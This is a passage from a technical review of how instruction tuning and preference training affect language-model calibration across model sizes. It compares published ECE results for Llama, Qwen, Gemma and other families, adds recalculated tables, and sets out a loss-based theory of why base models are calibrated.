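Instruction tuning generally harmed calibration, while accuracy stayed mostly stable. Tuning on Alpaca did more harm than tuning on OpenAssistant, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to Alpaca's less varied responses. The harm also grew with training time. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its ECE then rose quickly. Calibration loss can thus go from negative to positive with longer tuning on the same data, so unequal training time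 at different sizes could look like an effect of size.

The training method also affected calibration. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Additional epochs often raised the ECE by only about 0.001 with LoRA, but raised it visibly with ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to their Alpaca-tuned model and found no significant further damage to calibration, even after three epochs. This seems to conflict with the poor calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model. But Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which their own results show limits damage to calibration. The preference rankings came from GPT-4 rather than from people, and tuning on Alpaca had already harmed the model's calibration before RLHF began. Their result therefore does not show that RLHF is harmless in general.

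### Why scale need not repair aligned models

Larger base models are better calibrated, but these studies don show whether the same is true of aligned models. Zhu and colleagues' paper is about aligned models, and it lists increasing model scale among the possible ways to improve calibration. Kadavath and colleagues were more cautious, listing their focus on pre-trained models as a limitation and saying that models fine-tuned for a specific purpose would not be so well calibrated.

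The inference is flawed because an aligned model's ECE is its base model's ECE plus the calibration lost in alignment. The experiments on base models show how base ECE changes with size, but each alignment experiment gives at most one value for the calibration lost, which is not enough to show a trend.

If the loss is the same at every size, larger models will be better calibrated after tuning only by as much as their base models are better calibrated. GPT-4's base model leaves very little room for such improvement. A larger model with a perfectly calibrated base and the same loss of 0.067 would have an ECE of 0.067 after tuning, compared with GPT-4's 0.074. Nearly all of GPT-4's error after tuning came from the tuning, so greater scale could reduce that error substantially only by making the loss smaller. None of the three studies tested whether it does.

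The loss could also grow with size. For example, a small model's ECE might rise from 0.18 to 0.20 in tuning, while a large model's rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The large model is better calibrated both before and after tuning, but it loses four times as much calibration. Someone who compared only the two base models, or only the two aligned ones, would conclude that scale helps and miss the larger loss.

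The FLAN-T5 results are the closest these studies come to evidence about aligned models of different sizes. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report results for four more model families. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, while LLaMA had outliers. FLAN-T5 is instruction-tuned, so its results show that larger models can still be better calibrated after at least one kind of alignment tuning.

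However, Zhu and colleagues did not test the T5 base models behind FLAN-T5, so the large FLAN-T5 models could have lost more calibration than the small ones, as in the invented example. FLAN-T5 was also instruction-tuned without RLHF, so its trend might not hold for chat models trained on preferences. And where the larger versions were more accurate, part of the fall in ECE could have come from the higher accuracy alone.

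Combining the three studies does not isolate the effect of model size. LLaMA-7B is presumably much smaller than GPT-4, but the two also differ in their pre-training data, tuning data and training methods. The size of Anthropic's RLHF model is unknown, and the main result for that model is a temperature rather than a calibration loss.

Whether larger base models are better calibrated may depend on how confidence is measured. Nakkiran and colleagues later found that the calibration of base models hardly depended on size when they measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. If that holds, the improvement with size seen in the probabilities models assign to answer options may not extend to the free-form answers people usually want from an assistant, even before alignment tuning.

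## Small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 at 4 and 27 billion. When they measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, the larger model in each family lost at most about half as much calibration as the smaller one. Much of this difference arose because the larger models made fewer errors. When the researchers instead asked the models how confident they were, the larger model often lost more calibration than the smaller one.

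### Three conditions for each model

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mainly wanted to know where the overconfidence of aligned models comes from. By their account, earlier studies had tested aligned models only inside the chat template, so nobody could tell how much of the damage came from the training and how much from the format. They therefore tested each model in three conditions:

- **Base:** The base model reads plain text: a line announcing a multiple-choice question, the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:".
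- **Aligned, no template:** The aligned model reads exactly the same text.
- **Aligned, with template:** The question stands in the user's turn, and "Answer:" opens the assistant's turn.

All the questions came from MMLU. In each condition, the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token were recorded. Adding the template also changed the prompt's wording slightly, because the opening line then included an instruction to answer the question. The ECE was calculated using ten bins of equal width.

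| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | No template: accuracy | No template: ECE | With template: accuracy | With template: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 68.8% | 0.118 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 78.6% | 0.080 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 69.8% | 0.240 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 82.1% | 0.113 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
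| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 57.0% | 0.384 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.4% | 0.223 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

ECE is higher in the aligned model with its template than in the base model. The increase is 0.100 for Llama 8B and 0.052 for Llama 70B, 0.199 for Qwen3 4B and 0.098 for Qwen3 30B, and 0.360 for Gemma 4B and 0.143 for Gemma 27B. Accuracy also rises in all six models, so the higher ECE does not come from extra mistakes.

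The larger models also lost less calibration without the template, so the template does not explain their advantage. Their losses without it were 37% to 44% of the small models' losses, an even lower proportion than with it. On average, training added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027. The amount the template added had no clear link to model size. It added more to the smaller model in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen3 it added 0.002 to the smaller model and 0.024 to the larger.

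Calibration loss varied at least as much between families as between sizes. Gemma 27B lost more calibration than Llama 8B, and the loss among the three small models ranged from 0.100 to 0.360. Different tuning recipes may partly explain this. The direction of the effect is disputed for Qwen3, since a sweep over more of its sizes found that post-training improved calibration.

"Size" is also ambiguous for Qwen3. Its 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model does. The Llama and Gemma pairs don't have this ambiguity.

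### How much of the advantage comes from accuracy

The error-rate ceiling depends on how the ECE was calculated, and the reported scores don't match the described method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted the probabilities of all four options. A model that is always certain of one letter would then have an ECE of half its error rate. For Gemma 4B, which got 41.9% of the questions wrong, that would be 0.21, but the reported ECE is 0.421. Certainty would also give a Brier score of 0.21 with all four options counted, but the reported score is 0.416. Both reported scores fit a calculation that counts only the chosen answer, so the right ceiling is the full error rate.

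The next table divides each aligned model's ECE by that ceiling. It also gives the implied average confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE if the model is overconfident in every bin. Both quantities are calculated here from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' published results with the template in use, and neither appears in their paper.

| Model | Calibration loss | Error rate | Share of the ceiling | Implied average confidence |
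|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.100 | 30.9% | 54% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.052 | 20.7% | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.199 | 27.0% | 89% | 97% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.098 | 16.8% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.360 | 41.9% | 101% | about 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 25.5% | 96% | 99% |

Most of the larger models' advantage disappears. The two Llama models have almost the same share, while the shares differ by eight percentage points in Qwen3 and five in Gemma. Gemma 4B's share is slightly above 100%, which can happen if a few of its bins were underconfident.

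The implied confidence shows why. Both Qwen3 models were about 97% confident on average, but one was right 73% of the time and the other 83%. They closely resemble the two invented models that were always 98% confident. Their ECEs differ by 0.104, almost exactly the 0.102 difference in their accuracies. The Gemma models are similar, with confidence close to 100% at both sizes. The larger Llama model was about four points more confident than the smaller one, but ten points more accurate.

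This does not prove that tuning affected both sizes equally. If tuning multiplied the base model's log-odds, the more accurate model should have ended up with the higher share, but none of the larger models did.

A rough calculation suggests that tuning distorted the larger Llama and Qwen3 models less than the smaller ones, even after allowing for accuracy. It assumes that questions had two options, that tuning left accuracy unchanged at the aligned model's level, and that each base model was calibrated and equally confident in every answer. To reach the implied average confidence, tuning would then have had to multiply log-odds by 2.2 in Llama 8B but 1.7 in Llama 70B, and by 3.5 in Qwen3 4B but 2.2 in Qwen3 30B. The factors themselves mean little, because MMLU has four options and real confidence varies. Temperatures fitted to the base and aligned versions of each model would be a much better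 test, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not fit any.

Dividing the calibration loss, rather than the aligned model's ECE, by the error rate preserves more of the larger models' advantage. The ratio is 32% for the smaller Llama model and 25% for the larger one, 74% and 58% for Qwen3, and 86% and 56% for Gemma. The advantage is better preserved because the larger base models already had more calibration error relative to their number of mistakes. Gemma 27B's base model had the highest ECE of the six, but ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If Gemma 27B started out underconfident, its confidence moved further during tuning than its calibration loss of 0.143 suggests.

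The ECE figures for the base models may also be mostly noise. Of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report, 15 match a whole number of right answers out of 285 to the second decimal place, which is unlikely to be chance. That would be five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, whereas the full test set has about 14,000 questions. If most of the results rest on 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about 0.05. Five of the six base models are close to that value, so small differences between them are weak evidence of real differences in calibration. The three accuracies that don't fit all belong to aligned Gemma models, which may have answered a different number of questions than their base versions did.

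A sample of this size would still support the main result for Qwen3. The standard error of the difference between two aligned models' ECEs would be roughly 0.03. The gap between the Qwen3 models is more than three times that, but the gap of 0.058 between the Llama models is only about twice. Each of the four models' shares of the ceiling would be based on between 48 and 88 wrong answers, so the one-point difference between the Llama models is not meaningful, and even the eight-point difference between the Qwen3 models is uncertain.

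### When the models are asked for their confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison using the confidence the models expressed when asked. They measured it in three ways, as the probability of the token "True", as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases. For the percentages and phrases, they took each permitted reply's log-probability, subtracted its log-probability without the question, and chose the reply with the highest result. The subtraction kept a reply from being chosen just because it is probable in any context.

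The model also had to judge all four options in turn, instead of only the one it chose. One in four options is right, so a model that gives 100% confidence to every option has an ECE of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, whatever its accuracy on the questions. This ceiling is the same for small and large models, so higher accuracy does not automatically leave less room for overconfidence. Higher accuracy can still help, because a more accurate model can reject more of the wrong options.

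The table shows the calibration loss, calculated from the ECEs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report. Each cell gives the loss without the template, then with it.

| Model | Token "True" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.089 / 0.042 | 0.301 / 0.165 | 0.061 / 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.048 / 0.086 | 0.040 / 0.240 | 0.041 / 0.177 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.063 / 0.051 | 0.131 / 0.200 | 0.090 / 0.132 |
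| Qwen3 30B | 0.101 / 0.061 | 0.180 / 0.272 | 0.098 / 0.209 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.557 / 0.634 | 0.257 / 0.257 | 0.197 / 0.203 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.197 / 0.275 | 0.025 / 0.156 | 0.190 / 0.120 |

With the template, the larger model lost more calibration in all the Llama and Qwen3 comparisons, six of the nine. Without the template, it lost more only in the three Qwen3 comparisons. The larger Gemma model lost less in every comparison, though without the template the difference for phrases was tiny.

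Which of the two Llama 3.1 models lost more calibration depended on the prompt format. When the models gave percentages without the template, the 8-billion-parameter model lost more than seven times as much as the 70-billion-parameter one. Adding the template, with no change to either model's training, lowered the small model's loss and raised the large model's sixfold, which reversed the order. Anyone who tested only one of the two formats would have found a clear effect of size.

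The larger models may have lost more calibration because they started with lower expected calibration error (ECE). Llama 70B's base model had an ECE of 0.173 for percentages, compared with 0.348 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so it was further from the ceiling of 0.75. Dividing each loss by that distance makes the two Llama models almost equal for percentages, at 41% for the smaller and 42% for the larger. But the larger model still loses more in the same six comparisons after this adjustment, and the gaps for Qwen3 remain substantial.

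A model that loses more calibration in alignment tuning can still end up better calibrated for the user. With the template, the larger aligned model had the lower ECE in six of the nine comparisons. In Llama, for example, the ECE based on the token "True" was 0.113 for the large model and 0.233 for the small one. The large model lost more calibration because its base version was very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.027.

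The percentages and phrases are weak evidence about calibration loss because several base models did badly on them. Gemma 27B's base model had an ECE of 0.521 for percentages, part of which may reflect a failure to follow the instruction. Using the token "True" requires less of a base model. On that measure, with the template, the larger model lost more calibration than the smaller one in Llama and Qwen3 but much less in Gemma.

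### Greater confidence in answers from the assistant's turn

The template matters partly because models judge an answer differently depending on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the assistant's turn and once with it in the user's. The models were more confident in answers in the assistant's turn, which the researchers call ownership bias. The term somewhat overstates the finding, because the answers placed in the assistant's turn included all four options, even those the model would not have chosen. The models were also asked whether "your answer" was correct in the first case and whether "the answer" was correct in the second.

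This is how many percentage points of confidence the aligned models added on MMLU when the answer stood in the assistant's turn:

| Model | Token "True" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |

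The larger model had the smaller bias in six of the nine comparisons. For the token "True", this held in all three families, but for percentages the bias was much larger in Qwen3 30B and Gemma 27B than in their small counterparts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the same test on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options. Across all four question sets, the larger model had the smaller bias in 25 of 36 comparisons, including 11 of 12 for Llama and 6 of 12 for Qwen3.

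Moving the answer to the user's turn also weakens the finding that larger models lose more calibration. When the loss is recalculated with the ECEs for that format, the larger model loses more in four of the nine comparisons instead of six.

### Earlier results for Llama 3 and Qwen2

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, had already compared base and aligned versions of seven models. The only pair that allows a comparison by size is Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

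The researchers calculated both the ECE and the static calibration error (SCE), which includes the model's confidence in every option instead of only the chosen one. They measured confidence in three ways. The first was the usual probability of the option's letter. The other two scored the full text of each option as a continuation of the question, using either the sum of its token scores or only the lowest one. Oh and Hwang introduced the lowest-score method because options often share most of their wording, as when several give the same unit after different numbers.

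Whether alignment appeared to harm calibration depended on these choices. With summed scores, the ECE fell after alignment in some cases, including Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, while the SCE rose or barely changed. With the lowest token score, even the SCE fell for Llama 3 8B, by 1.25% on HellaSwag and 2.67% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. With option probability, the SCE rose for every model on every task. Oh and Hwang consider the SCE with option probability the strictest combination, and conclude that alignment harms calibration.

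The models were then ranked by the relative change in their SCE under option probability. Llama 3 8B changed more than Llama 3 70B on every task except MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and Qwen2-72B changed least on every task. This agrees with the option probability results for Llama 3.1 but adds little about the cause. Relative change depends heavily on each base model's small initial error, and the ranking doesn't adjust for accuracy or show whether two models were far apart or nearly tied.

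Oh and Hwang attribute the stable ranking to the data and algorithms used in alignment, not to size. The results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters support this explanation. OLMo-7B changed most on every task, while Mistral-7B ranked below Llama 3 70B on HellaSwag and MedMCQA, so models of nearly the same size covered almost the whole range.

### Tuned models at more sizes

Two studies follow aligned models over more sizes, though neither gives the base models' own ECE at each size. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, looked for ways to repair aligned models with the help of their base versions. On MMLU, the aligned models' ECE fell with size in both families for which they list several sizes:

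| Model | ECE after alignment | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.084 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 0.247 | 0.090 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.220 | 0.086 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.086 |

The last column is nearly constant, probably because Luo and colleagues averaged separate ECEs for the 57 subjects. A subject may have only about a hundred questions, so chance alone produces a sizeable ECE. If about 0.085 of each figure is such noise, the error that tuning could have caused is about half as large in Llama 3 70B as in Llama 3 8B. That matches the ratio in Llama 3.1, but the tables don't include accuracies, so the share of the ceiling is unknown.

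Luo and colleagues observe that ECE also fell steadily with size on MedMCQA. In their results on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, the ECE of the aligned Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.358 at 7 billion parameters to 0.328 at 14 billion and 0.222 at 32 billion, then rose to 0.307 at 72 billion. The figure for the smallest model may contain an error, because temperature scaling cut its ECE to 0.055 but left its Brier score unchanged, though this would not affect the rise from 32 to 72 billion.

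In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied written answers from the same Qwen2.5 models. They asked the aligned models questions from TriviaQA and took the average token probability in each reply as the confidence. They then fed the same replies to the base model and averaged the probabilities it gave to the same tokens. Both confidences concern the same answers, so accuracy is identical and any difference in ECE comes from confidence alone.

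| Qwen2.5 model | ECE with the aligned model's confidence | ECE with the base model's confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.229 |
| 14B | 0.269 | 0.066 | 0.202 |
| 32B | 0.266 | 0.054 | 0.212 |
| 72B | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.165 |

The difference is not quite a calibration loss, because the base model scores the aligned model's answers instead of giving its own. It might also assign low probabilities to a reply because the wording is unusual for it. The result is still informative, because the difference shrinks by only 28% as the number of parameters grows tenfold, and rises slightly between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

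Accuracy could explain all of that decline. Tan and colleagues do not report accuracy by model size, but Yang and colleagues found that the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models answered 41.4% and 71.7% of their TriviaQA questions correctly. With those accuracies, the aligned models' ECEs would be 58% and 74% of the ceiling, so the larger model would be closer to its maximum possible overconfidence. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different prompts and grading methods.

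Differences between studies can be as large as the effect of size. Tan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.107 on MMLU for the aligned Llama 3.1 8B, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report 0.167. That difference of 0.060 is as large as the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found between Llama 8B and 70B. Among other differences in method, Tan and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt.

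### Holding the tuning data fixed

All the comparisons so far use models already tuned by their developers. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters themselves, using the same instruction data for each. This removes the largest weakness of comparing released models, although it covers only instruction tuning and not preference training.

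Huang and colleagues studied label smoothing, which changes the target the model learns from. Ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to put all its probability on the next token of the sample response. Smoothing spreads a small part of the target, usually 10%, evenly over the whole vocabulary, which discourages extreme confidence. It improved the calibration of the 8-billion-parameter model but did much less for the two smaller ones. They argue that small models with large vocabularies are less able to become overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

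If that is right, larger models should lose more calibration than smaller ones when tuned on the same data, contrary to the trend in the released models. But the benefit of smoothing only indirectly indicates how much calibration a model lost in tuning. In the same study, the small Gemma 2 2B was by far the worst calibrated model on MMLU, with an ECE of about 0.34 to 0.35 without smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a feature of Gemma 2 that limits the scores used to compute its probabilities.

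The choice of tuning data made a large difference even within one model. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B had an ECE on MMLU of 0.113 after tuning on Alpaca, 0.050 after Tulu3Mixture and 0.038 after OpenHermes, three collections of instructions and responses. Its accuracy hardly changed, staying between 63.8% and 65.4%. The largest ECE was about three times the smallest, a larger ratio than between the two sizes of any model family that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

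A follow-up by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, includes the ECE of the base models. They tuned Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data and tested them on MMLU translated into 42 languages. After tuning on OpenHermes, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B each answered 37.2% of the questions correctly, so they had the same ceiling. But Gemma's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317, while Mistral's rose only from 0.041 to 0.053. Accuracy cannot explain that difference. Size might, but the two models also differ in architecture and pre-training data, and the researchers searched for a suitable learning rate instead of fixing one.

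Open recipes offer a way to separate the effect of model size from that of model family. The research institute Ai2 released Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 in several sizes, with a separate model for each stage of tuning. Luo and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on MedMCQA and found an ECE of 0.149 after instruction tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Tan and colleagues found 0.163, 0.196 and 0.212 on TriviaQA after the same three stages. Repeating these measurements on the larger versions, with the base models included, would show at which stage any effect of size arises.

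## Agreement among sampled answers in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Apple researchers Nakkiran and colleagues compared 28 base models and more than 30 tuned ones, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed, which works for free-form answers as well as multiple choice. Base models of almost every size were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many tuned models were overconfident, and their calibration error had little to do with their accuracy, except that it could not exceed their error rate.

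### From fifty replies to one calibration error

The prompt contains five solved examples followed by a question, which the model answers 50 times. The sampling temperature is 1, so the answers follow the model's own probabilities.

The researchers then group the replies by meaning. For mathematics problems answered briefly or with reasoning, a program extracts the final answer and puts it in a standard form. For full-sentence replies, the language model Qwen3-14B extracts the core answer. On trivia and factual questions, it also checks whether two answers mean the same thing, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" go in the same group.

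The model's confidence is the share of its replies that fall in the largest group. The question counts as answered correctly if that group's answer is correct.

Repeating this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset gives a confidence and an outcome for each question. Nakkiran and colleagues summarize them with SmoothECE, a version of the ECE without bins. It averages the gap between confidence and correctness over answers of similar confidence, giving more weight to those closest in confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, smoothing doesn't change the total gap, so the calibration error is still average confidence minus accuracy and still can't exceed the error rate.

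With fifty samples, the estimate of a true 70% share has a standard error of about six percentage points. Noise of that size could give even a perfectly calibrated model an error of around 0.01.

The study covers four datasets:

- **GSM8K:** grade-school mathematics problems.
- **OpenMathInstruct-2:** mostly competition-level mathematics.
- **TriviaQA:** trivia questions.
- **SimpleQA:** factual questions chosen because GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o found them hard.

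The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought). The base and tuned versions together went through more than 650 evaluations. The tuned models received the examples in their chat template, with added formatting instructions, so comparing them with the base models combines the effects of training and prompt format.

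### Why base models of different sizes are calibrated

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Calibration did not depend noticeably on size, and models with 1 billion parameters or fewer did well too.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss that pre-training minimizes, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its top answer on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. If all other answers are grouped together, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model to correct its overconfidence.

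The same reasoning applies at any confidence level. Let $c$ be the model's confidence on a group of questions and $\text{acc}(c)$ its accuracy on them. Multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite answer by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 1. At $\tau = 0$ nothing changes, and the slope of the average loss there is

$$\left.\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\tau}\right|_{\tau=0} = c - \text{acc}(c).$$

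If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a slightly negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, while a slightly positive $\tau$ lowers it if the model is underconfident. Some such adjustment helps unless the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence equals its accuracy at every level.

A model is locally loss-optimal for a family of adjustments if none of them lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for a particular family of adjustments to its confidence. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model that nearly meets one condition nearly meets the other.

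Small gaps have little effect on the loss. Closing the ten-point gap in the example lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, but closing a two-point gap at 70% confidence lowers it by less than 0.001. The training signal for removing the last point or two of miscalibration is therefore much weaker.

The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that pre-training produces any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Correcting confidence is easy only if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer, though it does not need to identify the right one. A model can plausibly make this prediction for a question about a capital city, but when it solves a problem in steps, it usually cannot predict its final answer before working through them.

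To test this, the researchers used five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation on GSM8K to train each model to immediately produce the answers it would normally reach, then measured how closely these predictions matched its actual answers. Models that predicted their own answers well were also well calibrated. The poor results came from models that wrote out their reasoning and from the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it answered in sentences.

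That last case suggests that size matters to a limited extent, since a very small model may be unable to predict its own answers. Otherwise the theory does not depend on the number of parameters, because a small model that is right less often can still be calibrated if it is also less confident.

The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions in that data could mislead a model. Base models can be poorly calibrated on other tasks too. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on identifying what a user wants, without solved examples. Tuning lowered the ECE from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it in five of the eight model pairs. The study approximated confidence in free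 text, so the base models' errors may partly reflect trouble with the format.

### What changes when training uses rewards

Reward-based tuning does not minimize cross-entropy, so the argument no longer applies. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and these are also the probabilities that each answer is correct. If each correct answer receives a reward of 1, sampling from these probabilities gives an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always giving the first answer gives 0.60.

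Training only on this reward would therefore push the model to give the first answer every time. Sampling agreement would rise to 100% while accuracy stayed at 60%, so the calibration error would be 0.40, equal to the ceiling. In this extreme case, model size affects calibration loss only through accuracy.

Real tuning may stop well short of that point. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive reward-based tuning, not that such tuning must damage it. The choice of reward also matters. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration, while their method of explicitly training for calibration improved it.

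The most direct evidence on training methods comes from three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with the same supervised tuning followed by DPO. When the models answered in sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Size and lineage cannot explain the difference because they are the same for all three.

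This comparison covers only one model size. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested supervised and DPO versions of the larger Mixtral-8x7B, but a different developer had tuned them. Any difference in calibration loss between the Mistral and Mixtral models could therefore come from the tuning recipe rather than model size.

Supervised tuning can worsen calibration, even though it minimizes cross-entropy. Tan and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was worse calibrated than its base model after every type of post-training they tested, including supervised tuning. They measured confidence by the average token probability of a reply, so their result doesn't directly contradict the Mistral comparison. Zhu and colleagues had also found that longer supervised tuning on the same data raised ECE.

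Overfitting could reconcile these results with the theory. Minimizing the loss on training examples produces calibration on new questions only if the loss on those questions is also low. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of language models usually stop pre-training before the loss on new data rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue past that point. Several passes through a small instruction dataset could overfit a language model in the same way.

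If so, larger models might lose more calibration than smaller ones in supervised tuning. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* links good calibration to a small difference between a model's error on training data and on new data, and suggests smaller models as one way to reduce it. None of these studies tested whether this applies to instruction tuning at different sizes.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe the scope of their main result differently in two versions of their abstract. In the November 2025 version, they attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. In the ICLR 2026 version, they attribute it to instruction tuning in general. The Mistral result better supports the narrower claim about reinforcement learning.

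### Calibration error against the ceiling

To study the effect of scale, Nakkiran and colleagues plotted every model's calibration error against its accuracy on each dataset. They separated overconfident from underconfident configurations, where a configuration is a base or tuned model combined with an answer style. They drew the error-rate ceiling as a dashed line for the overconfident configurations.

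Base models answering without reasoning showed no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Among overconfident configurations, higher accuracy lowered the maximum possible calibration error, but the two showed little correlation beyond that effect.

For tuned models that answer without reasoning, nearly all the calibration error is calibration loss, because their base models have calibration errors near zero. This result therefore applies approximately to calibration loss too. If the share of the ceiling is unrelated to accuracy, halving the rate of wrong answers would halve the average calibration loss.

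Such a pattern would be more consistent with tuning that pushes every model's confidence towards a similar high level than with tuning that multiplies log-odds. But Nakkiran and colleagues give no correlation coefficients for the plot, and a moderate trend in the share of the ceiling could be hard to see among scattered points.

The plot also uses accuracy in place of size, because developers often do not disclose their training data and computing budgets. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of overall capability but a poor substitute for the number of parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics could be as accurate on GSM8K as a much larger general model. If the larger model were more overconfident, the plot would show two different errors at the same accuracy without linking the difference to size.

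Combining families creates another problem, because their tuning recipes differ. If the share of the ceiling rose with size in one family and fell in another, the combined points could show no trend. Plotting the share against size within Qwen2.5 would be a better test, since the study includes base and tuned versions of that family at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

### Three sizes of Qwen3

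The detailed results for Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 allow a comparison within one model family. The table gives the calibration error of the base model first, then that of the tuned model.

| Qwen3 model | A few words | A sentence | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 / 0.941 | 0.017 / 0.490 | 0.230 / 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 / 0.947 | 0.031 / 0.507 | 0.203 / 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 / 0.951 | 0.024 / 0.504 | 0.202 / 0.154 |

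When the models answered in sentences, the calibration loss was 0.473, 0.476 and 0.480, from the smallest model to the largest. The loss was nearly constant even though the largest model has 3.5 times as many parameters as the smallest. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who measured option probability, found that Qwen3 4B lost about twice as much calibration as Qwen3 30B. The two studies differ in questions, format and range of model sizes, so the larger model's advantage may not hold for every kind of answer.

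A constant error could even mean that the larger models became more overconfident relative to their ceiling. For example, if accuracy rose from 30% to 40% while the error stayed at 0.50, the error would go from 71% to 83% of the ceiling. These accuracies are invented, since the study gives the real ones only in plots.

The errors for answers of a few words are suspiciously high. An error of 0.95 means that the model is almost always certain but right at most about 5% of the time. One possible cause is the way the program extracted answers. Qwen models sometimes started reasoning when asked for a single word, so the researchers discarded replies with more than 15 characters before the first line break. A short opening line that was not an answer would pass this filter, and the program might then count it as the answer in all 50 replies. The study does not report such a fault, but these figures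 are weak evidence about calibration loss until someone checks the replies.

### Reasoning can make agreement too low

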